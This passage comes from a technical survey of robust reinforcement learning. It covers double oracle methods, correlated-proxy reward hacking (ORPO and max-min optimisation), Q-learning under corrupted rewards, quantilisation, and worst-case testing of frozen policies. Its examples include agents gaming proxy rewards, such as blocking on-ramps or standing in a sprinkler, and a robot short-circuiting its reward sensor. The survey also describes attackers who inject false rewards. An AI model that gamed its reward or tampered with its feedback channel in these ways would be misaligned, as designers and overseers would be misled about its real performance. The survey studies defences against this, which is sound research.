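McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, gave a more general procedure, now usually called the double oracle algorithm. Their example was a robot that plans a path while an opponent places sensors. They treated the problem as a table with a row for each deterministic policy and a column for each cost function. The table is far too large to write down, so the procedure builds only the part it needs. With rewards and Q-learning, it runs as follows:

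1. Start with one policy and one reward function.
2. Compute the return of every policy found so far under every reward function found so far. Solve this small game by linear programming, which gives a probability for each policy and each reward function.
3. Average the reward functions with these probabilities, run Q-learning on the average, and add the resulting policy.
4. Find the reward function that is worst for the current mixture of policies, and add it.
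5. Return to step 2, unless neither addition improves its own side's result.

Step 3 is an ordinary learning problem because the return is linear in the reward. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) used Q-learning in this role for a computer security game, where the opponent's fixed mixture becomes part of the learner's environment. With known transitions, McMahan and colleagues found that their algorithms solved the robot problem at least ten times faster than solving the full linear program.

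Every round also bounds the best possible worst-case return, from above by the return in step 3 and from below by the mixture's return in step 4. If these are 0.52 and 0.49, the designer can stop with a mixture within 0.03 of the best. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) likewise uses the method in the hope of getting a good bound after a few rounds, well before convergence. The upper bound fails, though, if Q-learning has not found the best policy in step 3, and the procedure may then stop too early. It must finish if both sides have finitely many options, but *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

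A simpler loop that keeps only the latest policy and reward function can cycle. In the coin-flip example, the agent learns to take the first action, the adversary switches to the second reward function, the agent learns to take the second action, and the adversary switches back. Whenever training stops, the last greedy policy guarantees 0 instead of the mixture's ½. The same happens with a Euclidean budget, because the adversary lowers the rewards on the agent's current route and a greedy agent switches to another.

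To use a mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of each run and keeps it until the end. To get a single policy with the same return, a designer can average the policies' occupancy measures and divide each state's values by their total. In the corridor, an even mixture of "always down" and "always up" returns 0.405. Averaging their occupancy measures gives an agent that chooses at random between up and down in the top square and then keeps moving down, which also returns 0.405. Averaging their action probabilities instead gives an agent that moves at random in every square and returns 0.170.

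### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

To set a budget or a list, the designer must say how large the errors are or which rewards are possible. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the nominal reward, which it calls a proxy, correlates with the true reward in the situations that some reference policy visits. In one of its simulations, the proxy for a few self-driving cars is the average speed of all traffic. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained agent raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which left the cars there waiting indefinitely.

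Ordinary drivers almost never block a ramp, so a high correlation is weak evidence about this case. If a state-action pair makes up 0.01% of the reference policy's visits, its true reward could be 50 standard deviations below the average and still account for only a quarter of the variance. An interval of moderate width would not contain such an error.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turned this assumption into an uncertainty set and found its worst case exactly. Let μ0 be the visit frequencies of the reference policy, scaled to sum to 1, and let z(s,a) be the proxy, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over those visits. The set contains every reward whose correlation with z is c. It also fixes the mean and standard deviation, which do not affect the best policy and can be set to 0 and 1. Every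 reward in the set then has the form

c·z(s,a) + √(1−c²)·u(s,a)

where u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with z. The adversary can choose only u.

For a new policy with frequencies μ, write L = μ/μ0 for the ratio of the frequencies, m = Σ μ·z for its proxy return, and D = Σ μ²/μ0 − 1 for the χ² divergence, which measures how far its visits have moved from the reference. The adversary wants u to be low where L is high. The mean and the correlation with z are fixed, so it can use only the part of L that neither a constant nor z explains. This gives

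u = −(L − 1 − m·z) / √(D − m²)

and the worst-case return

c·m − √(1−c²) · √(D − m²)

Liu and colleagues derived this result with Lagrange multipliers. The reference policy has m = 0 and D = 0, so its worst-case return is 0. A policy with a positive worst-case return is therefore better than the reference under every reward in the set.

Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proved a lower bound on the same improvement:

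(1/c) · [ m − √(1−c²) · √D ]

Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) maximises the bracketed expression. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this bound is never above the exact worst case. ORPO also solves its own max-min problem over a coupled set, because the bracketed expression is the worst-case return when the errors in z average zero over the reference policy's visits and have a root-mean-square size of at most √(1−c²).

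Suppose a single decision has three actions. The reference policy plays them with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and their proxy values are √2, 0 and −√2.

| Policy | Exact, c = 0.5 | ORPO's bound, c = 0.5 | Exact, c = 0.9 | ORPO's bound, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions one and two equally | 0.354 | 0.189 | 0.636 | 0.443 |
| Always action one | −0.159 | −0.172 | 0.837 | 0.732 |

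At c = 0.5, the worst-case reward for always playing action one assigns −0.159 to action one and 0.866 to action two. Playing each action with equal probability is the best policy at this value of c, but always playing action one becomes better once c exceeds about 0.82.

### Penalising visits instead of actions

Both methods penalise changes in which states the agent visits. The KL penalty that is standard in training language models on human feedback instead compares action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulation of diabetes treatment to show why this can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference in each state, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They also prove that nearly all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

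They tested ORPO in five environments, including the traffic and glucose simulations described above. In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy reward ignores political costs. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler. The last task trains a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds.

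| Environment | Reference | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The language model makes a single decision for each prompt, so penalties on actions and on visits are the same in that experiment. The last two columns therefore differ only in which divergence is used. For each method, the experimenters picked the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer who does not know the true reward could not do.

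### The max-min method in the same environments

Liu and colleagues train with PPO instead of Q-learning because the penalty depends on the whole occupancy measure. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the current policy's visits from the reference policy's, and its output gives an estimate of L. ORPO also uses a discriminator, but updates it only a few times per round, and it tends to underestimate large ratios. Liu and colleagues train theirs for longer. In the next table, the true reward is on each environment's own scale, and the worst-case return is in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy. The reference scores differ somewhat from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, so scores are comparable only within a table.

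| Environment and c | True: reference | True: ORPO | True: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic, 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63.3 |
| Glucose (thousands), 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.71 |
| Tomatoes, 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model, 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

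The max-min method has a better worst-case return than ORPO in all five environments, often by a wide margin. ORPO earns more true reward in three of them but falls below the reference policy in the pandemic task. Part of the difference comes from the discriminator. With the longer training schedule, ORPO's worst-case return improves to −13,500 in traffic and to −1.09 in the tomato task, where it beats the max-min method.

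However, all the worst-case returns in the table are negative, while the reference policy's is 0. By the criterion that the method maximises, keeping the reference policy would have been better in every environment. The true optimum is at least 0, so the training did not come close to it. These results show that the method is less fragile than ORPO, but they do not guarantee improvement.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with non-negative weights. This makes the set of possible rewards smaller and lets a designer see which feature the adversary exploits. Liu and colleagues used this version only in the traffic and pandemic environments, where it earned true rewards of −675 and −9.90, higher than the general method. Its worst-case returns over the smaller set were 0.20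 and 0.65, so it guarantees an improvement on the reference within that set. When the adversary could use the true reward's features, some of which the training had left out, the worst-case returns dropped to −0.12 and −0.17.

The derivation for this version has a gap. To get a closed form, Liu and colleagues transform the features to make them uncorrelated, then require non-negative weights on the transformed features. If the original features are correlated, this constraint is not equivalent to requiring non-negative weights on the original features.

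### Choosing the correlation, and states without data

The designer has to supply c, and the results depend heavily on it. Liu and colleagues trained the traffic agent with nine values of c from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent earned a higher true reward than the reference policy only at 0.3 and 0.4. ORPO, with penalties matched to the same nine values, beat the reference policy for seven of them, partly because the matched penalties covered a narrow range.

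They say they chose the c with the best worst-case return. This rule is questionable because each c defines a different set, and a higher c makes the adversary weaker. It also does not fully explain their choices. In the tomato task, they used c = 0.4, which had a worst-case return of −1.37, although c = 0.2 had a better one of −0.72. The policy for c = 0.2 did spend about 200 times as much of its time on state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, which the worst-case returns do not account for.

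They also suggest a better approach, which is to obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's visits and estimate the correlation. With 100 independent samples and an estimate of 0.6, the usual 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.71. The designer can then train with the lower end, which is safe for any policy with a positive proxy return m because its worst-case return rises with c.

No such sample can help with state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. The correlation does not include them, so the adversary can make their rewards as low as it likes, and a policy that visits them even once in a million steps has no finite lower bound on its worst-case reward. The estimated ratio L should become very large at these pairs and keep the agent away, but the discriminator may miss them. It detected none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, and Liu and colleagues suspect that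 it may have failed to detect them.

A designer can restore a finite guarantee by stating the lowest reward that any pair could have. In the tomato task, the max-min policy spends 0.001% of its time on pairs that the reference policy never visited in 1,000 sampled runs, compared with 0.003% for ORPO with longer training and 0.025% for the original ORPO. If the lowest possible reward is −10,000 standard deviations, the worst-case returns are about −1.47 for the max-min policy, −1.40 for the longer-trained ORPO and −4.0 for the original ORPO. The max-min policy has a better worst-case return than the longer-trained ORPO only if the lowest possible reward is below about −13,500 standard deviations.

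## Learning when the observed rewards have been corrupted

The earlier methods look for a policy that does well over a whole uncertainty set. A different problem arises when there is one fixed true reward function, but some of the rewards the agent receives in training are false. For example, a sensor might sometimes fail, or someone might tamper with the feedback. The agent should try to recover the true reward from the data, and whether it can depends on how the false rewards arise.

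### What a few false rewards do to an average

Suppose an action always gives a reward of 1, but an attacker replaces 2% of the samples with −100. The mean of the samples is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, while the median is still 1.

Q-learning is vulnerable to corrupted rewards because its updates average over the samples. Maity and Mitra (2024) proved in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that ordinary tabular Q-learning with randomly timed false rewards converges to the optimal Q-function for the corrupted averages. In a version of their example, moving left earns a reward of 1 and moving right earns −1. An attacker who replaces 2% of the samples, with −99 for left and 99 for right, exactly swaps the two averages, and the agent learns to move right. With larger false rewards, the attacker can make the error arbitrarily large.

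The reward clipping that Mnih and colleagues used on Atari would limit the damage. It turns −100 into −1, so the average in the first example becomes 0.96. But clipping does not correct false rewards within the normal range.

The median works in the first example because the true reward never varies. If an action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, its mean reward is 2 and its median is 0, and the agent must estimate the mean. A robust method must therefore either model the corruption or find an estimate between the mean and the median.

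### Correcting random flips

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) assumed that the reward takes a few fixed levels and that noise turns one level into another with fixed probabilities, which form a confusion matrix C. The agent replaces each observed reward with a corrected one whose average equals the true reward.

For two levels, let e₊ be the probability that a high reward r₊ appears as low, and e₋ the probability that a low reward r₋ appears as high. The corrected rewards x₊ and x₋ must satisfy

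(1 − e₊) · x₊ + e₊ · x₋ = r₊

e₋ · x₊ + (1 − e₋) · x₋ = r₋

The solution is

x₊ = ( (1 − e₋) · r₊ − e₊ · r₋ ) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

x₋ = ( (1 − e₊) · r₋ − e₋ · r₊ ) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

With true rewards of 1 and 0 and flip rates of 20%, the agent replaces an observed 1 with 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 and an observed 0 with −0.2/0.6 ≈ −0.33. A true reward of 1 then averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and a true reward of 0 averages 0. With more than two reward levels, the corrected rewards are C⁻¹ times the vector of true levels, if C is invertible. Tabular Q-learning with these rewards converges to the correct Q-function under the usual conditions.

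With two reward levels, the correction often makes no difference to the best policy. At flip rates of 20%, a true reward r appears as 0.2 + 0.6r on average. The factor of 0.6 never changes the order of the policies. The extra 0.2 per step, like a uniform error radius, can change it only if the task can end. In the three-square corridor at γ = 0.9, walking back and forth forever appears to earn 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while walking to the exit appears to earn 1.03, so without the correction the agent would never leave. With more than two levels, the noise can change the best policy even in an endless task. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the model to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals and using a confusion matrix to describe how noise moves rewards between them.

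The correction makes the rewards noisier. Wang and colleagues proved a bound in which the number of samples grows as 1/det(C)², where det(C) = 1 − e₊ − e₋ for two reward levels with flip rates e₊ and e₋. This factor is about 2.8 when both flip rates are 20% and 100 when both are 45%. When both are 50%, the observed rewards carry no information, and the formula is undefined because det(C) is zero.

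If the designer does not know C, the agent can estimate it by treating the most frequent reward for each state-action pair as the true one and counting how often the others appear. This works only if each pair's true reward is fixed, because the agent could not distinguish random variation in the true reward from a random flip.

### The deep Q-learning experiments

The main test with deep Q-learning was Cartpole, where the true reward is 1 for every step and the noise turned some rewards into −1. The table gives DQN's average scores, out of a maximum of 200, from the published version of the paper (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020).

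| False rewards | No correction | Known flip rates | Estimated flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 187.2 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| 30% | 173.4 | 175.3 | 186.7 |
| 70% | 17.2 | 185.8 | 189.3 |

The average observed reward per step explains most of this pattern. It is 0.8 in the first row and 0.4 in the second, so keeping the pole up is still the best policy even without correction. In the third row it is −0.4, so an uncorrected agent maximizes its observed reward by dropping the pole at once. The score for estimated flip rates in that row is puzzling, because when 70% of the rewards are false, the most frequent reward is the wrong one, and the estimate described in the paper should have failed.

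Cartpole is also an easy test, since a method that always output a reward of 1 would pass it. For the harder Atari games, the experimenters used PPO and treated neighbouring frames as the same state, because an image rarely appears twice. Over five games, estimated corrections raised the average score by 84.6% with 10% false rewards and by 80.8% with 30%. The gains were uneven, and in Seaquest with 30% false rewards, the estimated correction lowered the score from 409 to 262.

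### An adversary who chooses when to lie

The correction assumes that flip rates depend only on the true reward and not, for example, on the state. An adversary who chooses when to flip rewards can defeat it without exceeding the expected number of flips.

Suppose action one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, action two gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. The designer expects 20% of the rewards to be false. The adversary falsifies exactly 20% of each action's samples, turning ones into zeros for action one and zeros into ones for action two. The observed averages are 0.4 and 0.7. The correction subtracts 0.2 and divides by 0.6, which gives 0.33 and 0.83. The agent prefers the worse action, and the correction has widened that action's apparent lead from 0.3 to 0.5.

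No other estimate from these data could do better, because the data fit true averages of 0.4 and 0.7 just as well as 0.6 and 0.5. The designer can conclude only that each true average lies within 0.2 of the observed one, which gives an interval uncertainty set, as in the single-decision case.

### A robust mean inside the Q-update

Methods from robust statistics need no model of how the false rewards look, only a limit on how many there are. In Maity and Mitra's 2024 paper, the adversary knows the whole problem and sees all the data. It may replace rewards with any numbers it likes, in at most a share ε of the rounds up to any point. In every round, a simulator supplies one reward and one next state for each state-action pair. The algorithm then does the following for each pair:

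1. Add the new reward to the list of all rewards observed for this pair.
2. Split the list in half. Use the first half to find a low and a high cut-off, so that a fixed share of its values lies beyond each.
3. Move every value in the second half that lies beyond a cut-off to that cut-off, and average the results.
4. If this average is implausibly large, reduce it to a preset limit.
5. Update the Q-value as usual, but with this average in place of the latest reward.

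The third step gives a trimmed mean. For M samples with standard deviation σ, its error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

σ · ( √ε + √( log(4/δ)/M ) )

This bound does not depend on how large the false rewards are. The fourth step covers the rare cases in which the bound fails.

For ε below 1/16, the final Q-values are wrong by at most a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds, plus a constant times

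r̄ · √ε / (1 − γ)

where r̄ limits the size of the rewards. The second term does not shrink with more data. With r̄ = 1, 1% false rewards and γ = 0.99, it is 10 times the constant, while no true Q-value can exceed 100.

The proof requires heavy trimming, which causes errors when rewards are rare. The share of rewards beyond each cut-off is 8ε + 24·log(4/δ)/M, so with 2% false rewards it is always above 16%. If an action gives a reward of 10 in a tenth of the cases and 0 otherwise, both cut-offs are 0, and the estimate stays at 0 instead of 1 however many samples the agent collects. The bound's constant is large enough to allow this error. A designer could trim less, but the proof would no longer apply.

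The cut-offs also exist only after about 1,800 samples of each state-action pair, given 100 states, four actions, a million rounds, 2% false rewards and 95% overall confidence. The paper's proof already uses the error bound after 50 samples per pair, so it needs a longer starting phase.

### Why some error is unavoidable

The 2024 paper argued only informally that the √ε term is necessary. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) proved it by showing that for any learning method, there is a problem in which its error is at least a constant times σ√ε/(1 − γ) with probability at least ¼.

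A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an adversary controls 1% of an agent's reward samples (ε = 0.01), and the agent observes a reward of 10 in 1% of its samples and 0 in the rest. The true reward may always be 0, and the adversary planted the tens. Or the tens may be genuine, and the adversary's samples look just like the others. The true mean is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, where the standard deviation σ is about 1, so the means differ by about σ√ε. No method can distinguish the two cases from rewards alone. If the agent stays in this state forever at γ = 0.99, the Q-value is 0 in the first case and 10 in the second, so any estimate is wrong by at least 5 in one of them.

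The bound is zero if the true rewards never vary. In that case, with enough samples, the median of each pair's observed rewards equals the true reward, provided that fewer than half of the observed rewards are false.

### Learning from a single run

The 2025 paper also does without a simulator. The agent learns from one long run, seeing one state-action pair at a time, as in ordinary Q-learning. The adversary is weaker, because a coin flip decides at each step whether it may replace the reward with a value of its choice.

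The upper bound in that paper has the same form as before, except that the corruption term is divided by λ, the least visited pair's share of visits. With 400 pairs, λ is at most 1/400, so the term is at least 400 times as large. The lower bound has no such factor, which left open whether rarely visited pairs make corruption worse.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, removed the factor of 1/λ from the corruption term, which now matches the lower bound up to a constant. Their algorithm collects a long batch of data, computes a trimmed mean for each state-action pair, and then updates the whole table once. It makes only about 280 updates in a million steps at γ = 0.9. The method also handles false reports of the next state, which add an error proportional to ε/(1 − γ)².

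This result depends on the corruption being randomly timed. An adversary who could falsify 1% of the samples at moments of its choice could replace every reward of a pair that receives 0.25% of the visits, leaving the agent with no true data about that pair. The 2024 algorithm could allow for adversarial timing only because its simulator sampled every pair in every round.

In one simulated test with 100 states and 40 actions, the adversary replaced up to 1% of the rewards with −1,000,000. Ordinary Q-learning made large errors, while the batch method settled close to the correct values. These false rewards are easy to recognise, and simple clipping would remove most of their effect. False rewards within the normal range, like the tens above, would have been a harder test.

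### Is anything comparable proved for neural networks?

All three algorithms use tables, and Maity and Mitra leave function approximation to future work. Wang and colleagues also prove convergence only for finite tables, although they ran experiments with networks. A companion paper, *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025), deals with temporal-difference learning, which evaluates a policy instead of improving it.

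Maity and Mitra cite two 2023 papers by Ye and co-authors on corrupted data with nonlinear or general function approximation. One covers regret in tasks with a fixed number of steps, and the other covers learning from a fixed dataset. Neither gives an error bound for a DQN that trains on corrupted rewards with a replay memory and a target network.

The tabular proofs do not extend easily to agents that take images as input. A trimmed mean needs many rewards from the same state-action pair, and such an agent may never visit the same state twice. It would have to pool similar states, and it could then mistake a real difference between their rewards for corruption.

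### When a state always shows the same false reward

Everything so far assumes that most rewards from each state-action pair are true. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies errors that repeat at every visit. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always shows the maximum. Every visit to the shower gives the same false reward, so neither a median nor a trimmed mean helps.

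Without further assumptions, no other method helps much either. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any true reward function and any corruption are possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the policy with the largest worst-case regret.

The proof pairs each true reward function r with its mirror image 1 − r. Each can be corrupted to produce the same observations, so the agent behaves the same way in both cases. Any reward it gains under r is lost under 1 − r, so its regrets in the two cases add up to at least the gap between the best and the worst policy under r. At least one of the regrets must be half that gap or more. The robot cannot tell whether the shower is bad and its sensor is broken, or the shower is good and the rewards for everything else are wrong.

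Everitt and colleagues then assumed that at most q states are corrupt. They chose not to limit the size of the error in each state, because in their examples a worthless state has a very high observed reward. Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself prevent high regret. Even in easy environments with many good states, an agent that maximises the observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. For 25 such states, this is 0.96 out of a possible 1.

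A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do just as badly. After it has seen every state, it settles on the one whose observed reward seems most promising. That state may be corrupt, and the agent has no data that could reveal the mistake.

### Checking one state's reward from another

The agent can overcome reward corruption if it learns about a state's reward while it is in a different state. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and each gives a report on both. If both reports give a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, these must be the true values, since otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent sees only the reward of the state it is in, so if it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1.

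In general, the agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote over the observations always gives the true reward. The Bayesian agent's average regret per step then falls to zero over time.

A person who evaluates situations while the robot is back in the laboratory could provide the safe observations. Everitt and colleagues suggest that stories about human values could also provide many observations from different places. Watching a person act helps less because it mostly reveals the value of nearby states. The theorem covers errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the report, but if the evaluator misjudges the shower itself, all the reports may agree and still be wrong.

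### Choosing at random among good states

An agent that has only the observed reward can still avoid relying on the single highest value by quantilising, which means choosing at random from all the options above a threshold. Everitt and colleagues took this idea from Jessica Taylor. In the simplest version, the agent explores every state, selects one at random from those with an observed reward of at least h, and stays there.

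Suppose that for every h, at most a share h of the N states has a true reward below h. About (1 − h)·N states then pass the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, and these may be worth nothing, so the expected true reward per step is at least

h · ( 1 − q/((1 − h)·N) )

The best threshold is h = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the average regret to

1 − ( 1 − √(q/N) )²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06.

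Randomising helps for the same reason as the coin flip in a single decision, but randomising over actions can work much less well than randomising over states. Suppose one action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A softmax policy with a uniform reference policy reaches the corrupt state at least 99% of the time, because it spreads its probability over actions. The quantilising agent chooses between the two states at random, so it picks the good one half the time.

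Everitt and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The true reward was 0.9 on the goal tiles and 0.1 on the other tiles. The table gives the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
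| Quantilising, h = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, h = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, h = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

All three thresholds admit only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile, so a uniform draw should earn about 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are mostly close to these values, but with one goal the two higher thresholds did much worse, and random variation is too small to explain the gap. The regret bound does not apply to this grid because too few tiles have a high reward.

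In most tasks an agent cannot collect a high reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues also defined an agent that draws from a set of whole policies. These policies are chosen to collect their rewards in different states, because otherwise many of them might be different routes to the same corrupt state. This agent must first estimate the value of every deterministic policy, which Everitt and colleagues consider impractical, and its bound is weak when the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

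## Testing whether a trained agent is robust

An agent's return under its training reward does not show how well it would do if that reward were wrong. The guarantees in the earlier sections help only if training reached the solution they describe, which is hard to confirm for a neural network. The designer can instead test the finished policy. For uncertain rewards, this takes fairly little computation, because one batch of runs can be used to compute the policy's return under any number of reward functions.

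### A procedure for a frozen policy

1. Before training, write down the nominal reward, the uncertainty set and the evidence for its size.
2. Train the robust policy, and an ordinary one for comparison, with several random seeds each.
3. Freeze each policy in the form the designer will deploy, including any randomness.
4. Run it many times from the usual starting states. For every visit to a state-action pair at step t, add γᵗ to that pair's total. Divide the totals by the number of runs to estimate μ.
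5. Find the reward function in the set with the lowest Σ μ(s,a) · r(s,a).
6. For every seed, report the worst-case return, the nominal return and the cost of robustness, which is the nominal return that the robust policy gives up compared with the ordinary one.

The test requires no retraining. A frozen policy chooses its actions from the state alone, so if the transitions stay the same, it visits the same states whatever the reward is. This doesn't hold if the agent keeps learning during the test or takes recent rewards as an input. If the transitions change, the tester needs new runs for each change.

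With μ fixed, step 5 minimises a linear function of the reward. Intervals and a shared Euclidean budget have the closed forms given earlier, a finite list requires computing one return per candidate, and other convex sets require solving a linear or convex program. This is often feasible even when the state space is large. For intervals, the tester only has to add up γᵗ · w(s,a) along each run. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance, the tester only needs one discounted total per feature, and the adversary then chooses the weights.

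A shared budget is harder because it requires ‖μ‖, and estimates of ‖μ‖ from small samples tend to be too high. Suppose each run makes 100 moves, spread at random over 10,000 pairs, with no discounting. The true value of ‖μ‖ is 1, but 100 runs give an estimate of about 1.41, because some pairs come up several times by chance and others never do. The tester can get an unbiased estimate of ‖μ‖² by estimating μ from two separate batches of runs, multiplying the two estimates for each pair and adding up the products.

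The single decision with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and a ball of radius 0.5 shows what a report could look like:

| Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always action one | 1.100 | 0.600 |
| Robust mixture | 1.020 | 0.630 |

The mixture raises the worst-case value by 0.030 but lowers the value in the other column by 0.080. A designer who maximises a weighted average of the two columns should prefer the mixture only if the worst case has more than about 73% of the weight.

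The tester should find the worst reward for each seed before averaging over seeds. In the coin-flip example, suppose half the seeds produce an agent that always takes the first action and the other half produce an agent that always takes the second. Each agent has a worst-case return of 0. If the tester instead averages the returns under each reward function and then takes the lower average, the result is ½, which none of the agents can guarantee.

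### Failures in rare states

Suppose a policy reaches a dangerous state in 0.1% of its runs, and the uncertainty set allows the reward there to be 10,000 lower than the nominal reward. Without discounting, this lowers the worst-case return by 10. But 1,000 test runs have a 37% chance of never reaching the state, in which case the estimated loss is zero.

A tester who names the dangerous state in advance can bound this hidden loss. If N runs never reach the state, the true probability of reaching it is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 1,000 such runs the hidden loss could still be 30, and lowering the bound to 1 takes 30,000. Starting extra runs near the state can show what the policy does there, but not how often it gets there.

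Rare states are especially important in worst-case tests because designers usually know least about the rewards there. A neural network that estimates visit frequencies may also miss these states. Liu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of such an estimate. Apart from a term for the network's own limitations, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving the rest of the bound takes 16 times as many samples. The bound averages the error over the reference policy's visits, so it does not cover state-action pairs that policy never visits. In their tests, Liu and colleagues left runs with such pairs out of the worst-case return and separately reported the share of visits to those pairs.

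### Soft actor-critic trained on the wrong reward

In the experiment described earlier, Husain and colleagues trained soft actor-critic with a bonus on low rewards and found that moderate regularisation worked best, as measured by the true return over 1,000 episodes. In the pendulum task, the agent must swing a pendulum up and balance it, and the highest possible reward is 0. With the bonus, a position with a true reward of −5 looked about as good as balancing.

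The bonus is random, but its standard deviation is only about 0.3, so over many visits the agent effectively learns from one fixed altered reward. The experimenters chose this alteration in advance, without looking at which states each policy visits. The test therefore does not measure a worst case, because an adversary would look for the most damaging change to each trained policy.

The experiment also differs from the frozen-policy test in that it tests how well a learning method performs when the training reward is wrong, so every new alteration requires another training run. To combine the two tests, a tester could treat the altered reward as the nominal one, allow the true rewards to be lower by up to a stated amount, and compute the worst-case return of each policy that Husain and colleagues trained.

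### Eysenbach and Levine's reward experiments

Eysenbach and Levine did use a worst-case reward. They trained soft actor-critic on four simulated control tasks with an entropy weight of 1/5, or β = 5, and five random seeds. One baseline was SVG-0, which trains a random policy without an entropy bonus. The other was a form of fictitious play, which here means ordinary reinforcement learning with an adversarial reward in each Bellman update. They scored the policies with the reward

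r(s,a) − log π(a|s)

In the learning curves, both soft actor-critic and SVG-0 reached high returns under the ordinary reward, but only soft actor-critic did well under the worst-case reward.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems. The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the test score is the return plus an entropy bonus. Soft actor-critic maximises the same quantity in training, except that it gives the entropy a weight of 1/5 instead of the 1 in the printed test formula. The baselines' training did not reward high entropy.

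With continuous actions, the entropy term can dominate the score. Suppose a policy controls six joints and adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. Its entropy is about −19 per step, so the entropy term subtracts about 19,000 points over 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs. The experiment confirms that soft actor-critic optimises its own objective, but it does not show that the agent is robust to the rewards a designer would consider possible.

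The single-decision experiments in the 2019 paper have the same limitation. Eysenbach and Levine generated ten problems with five actions each, with mean rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution and noisy observations. The maximum-entropy method reached the best possible worst-case reward over the set of reward functions that its entropy bonus defines. Fictitious play failed when it received only the reward of the chosen action, but did about as well as the maximum-entropy method when it received the rewards of all five. Their later test with listed reward functions is better evidence because the list did not come from the method.

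The 2019 paper also tested an agent on a task with an uncertain goal and no adversary. One of five actions is correct, the agent knows only the probability p(a) of each, and it keeps trying with the same policy until it succeeds. The expected number of attempts is lowest when it chooses each action in proportion to √p(a), and a maximum-entropy agent learned to do this. With two actions and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the best policy is to choose the likelier action two-thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 attempts on average. An agent that always chooses the likelier action never succeeds if the other one is correct.

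### Their experiments on changed dynamics

Like the tests of R² double DQN, most of the other experiments in the 2021 paper changed something other than the reward function.

| Change during testing | Test runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
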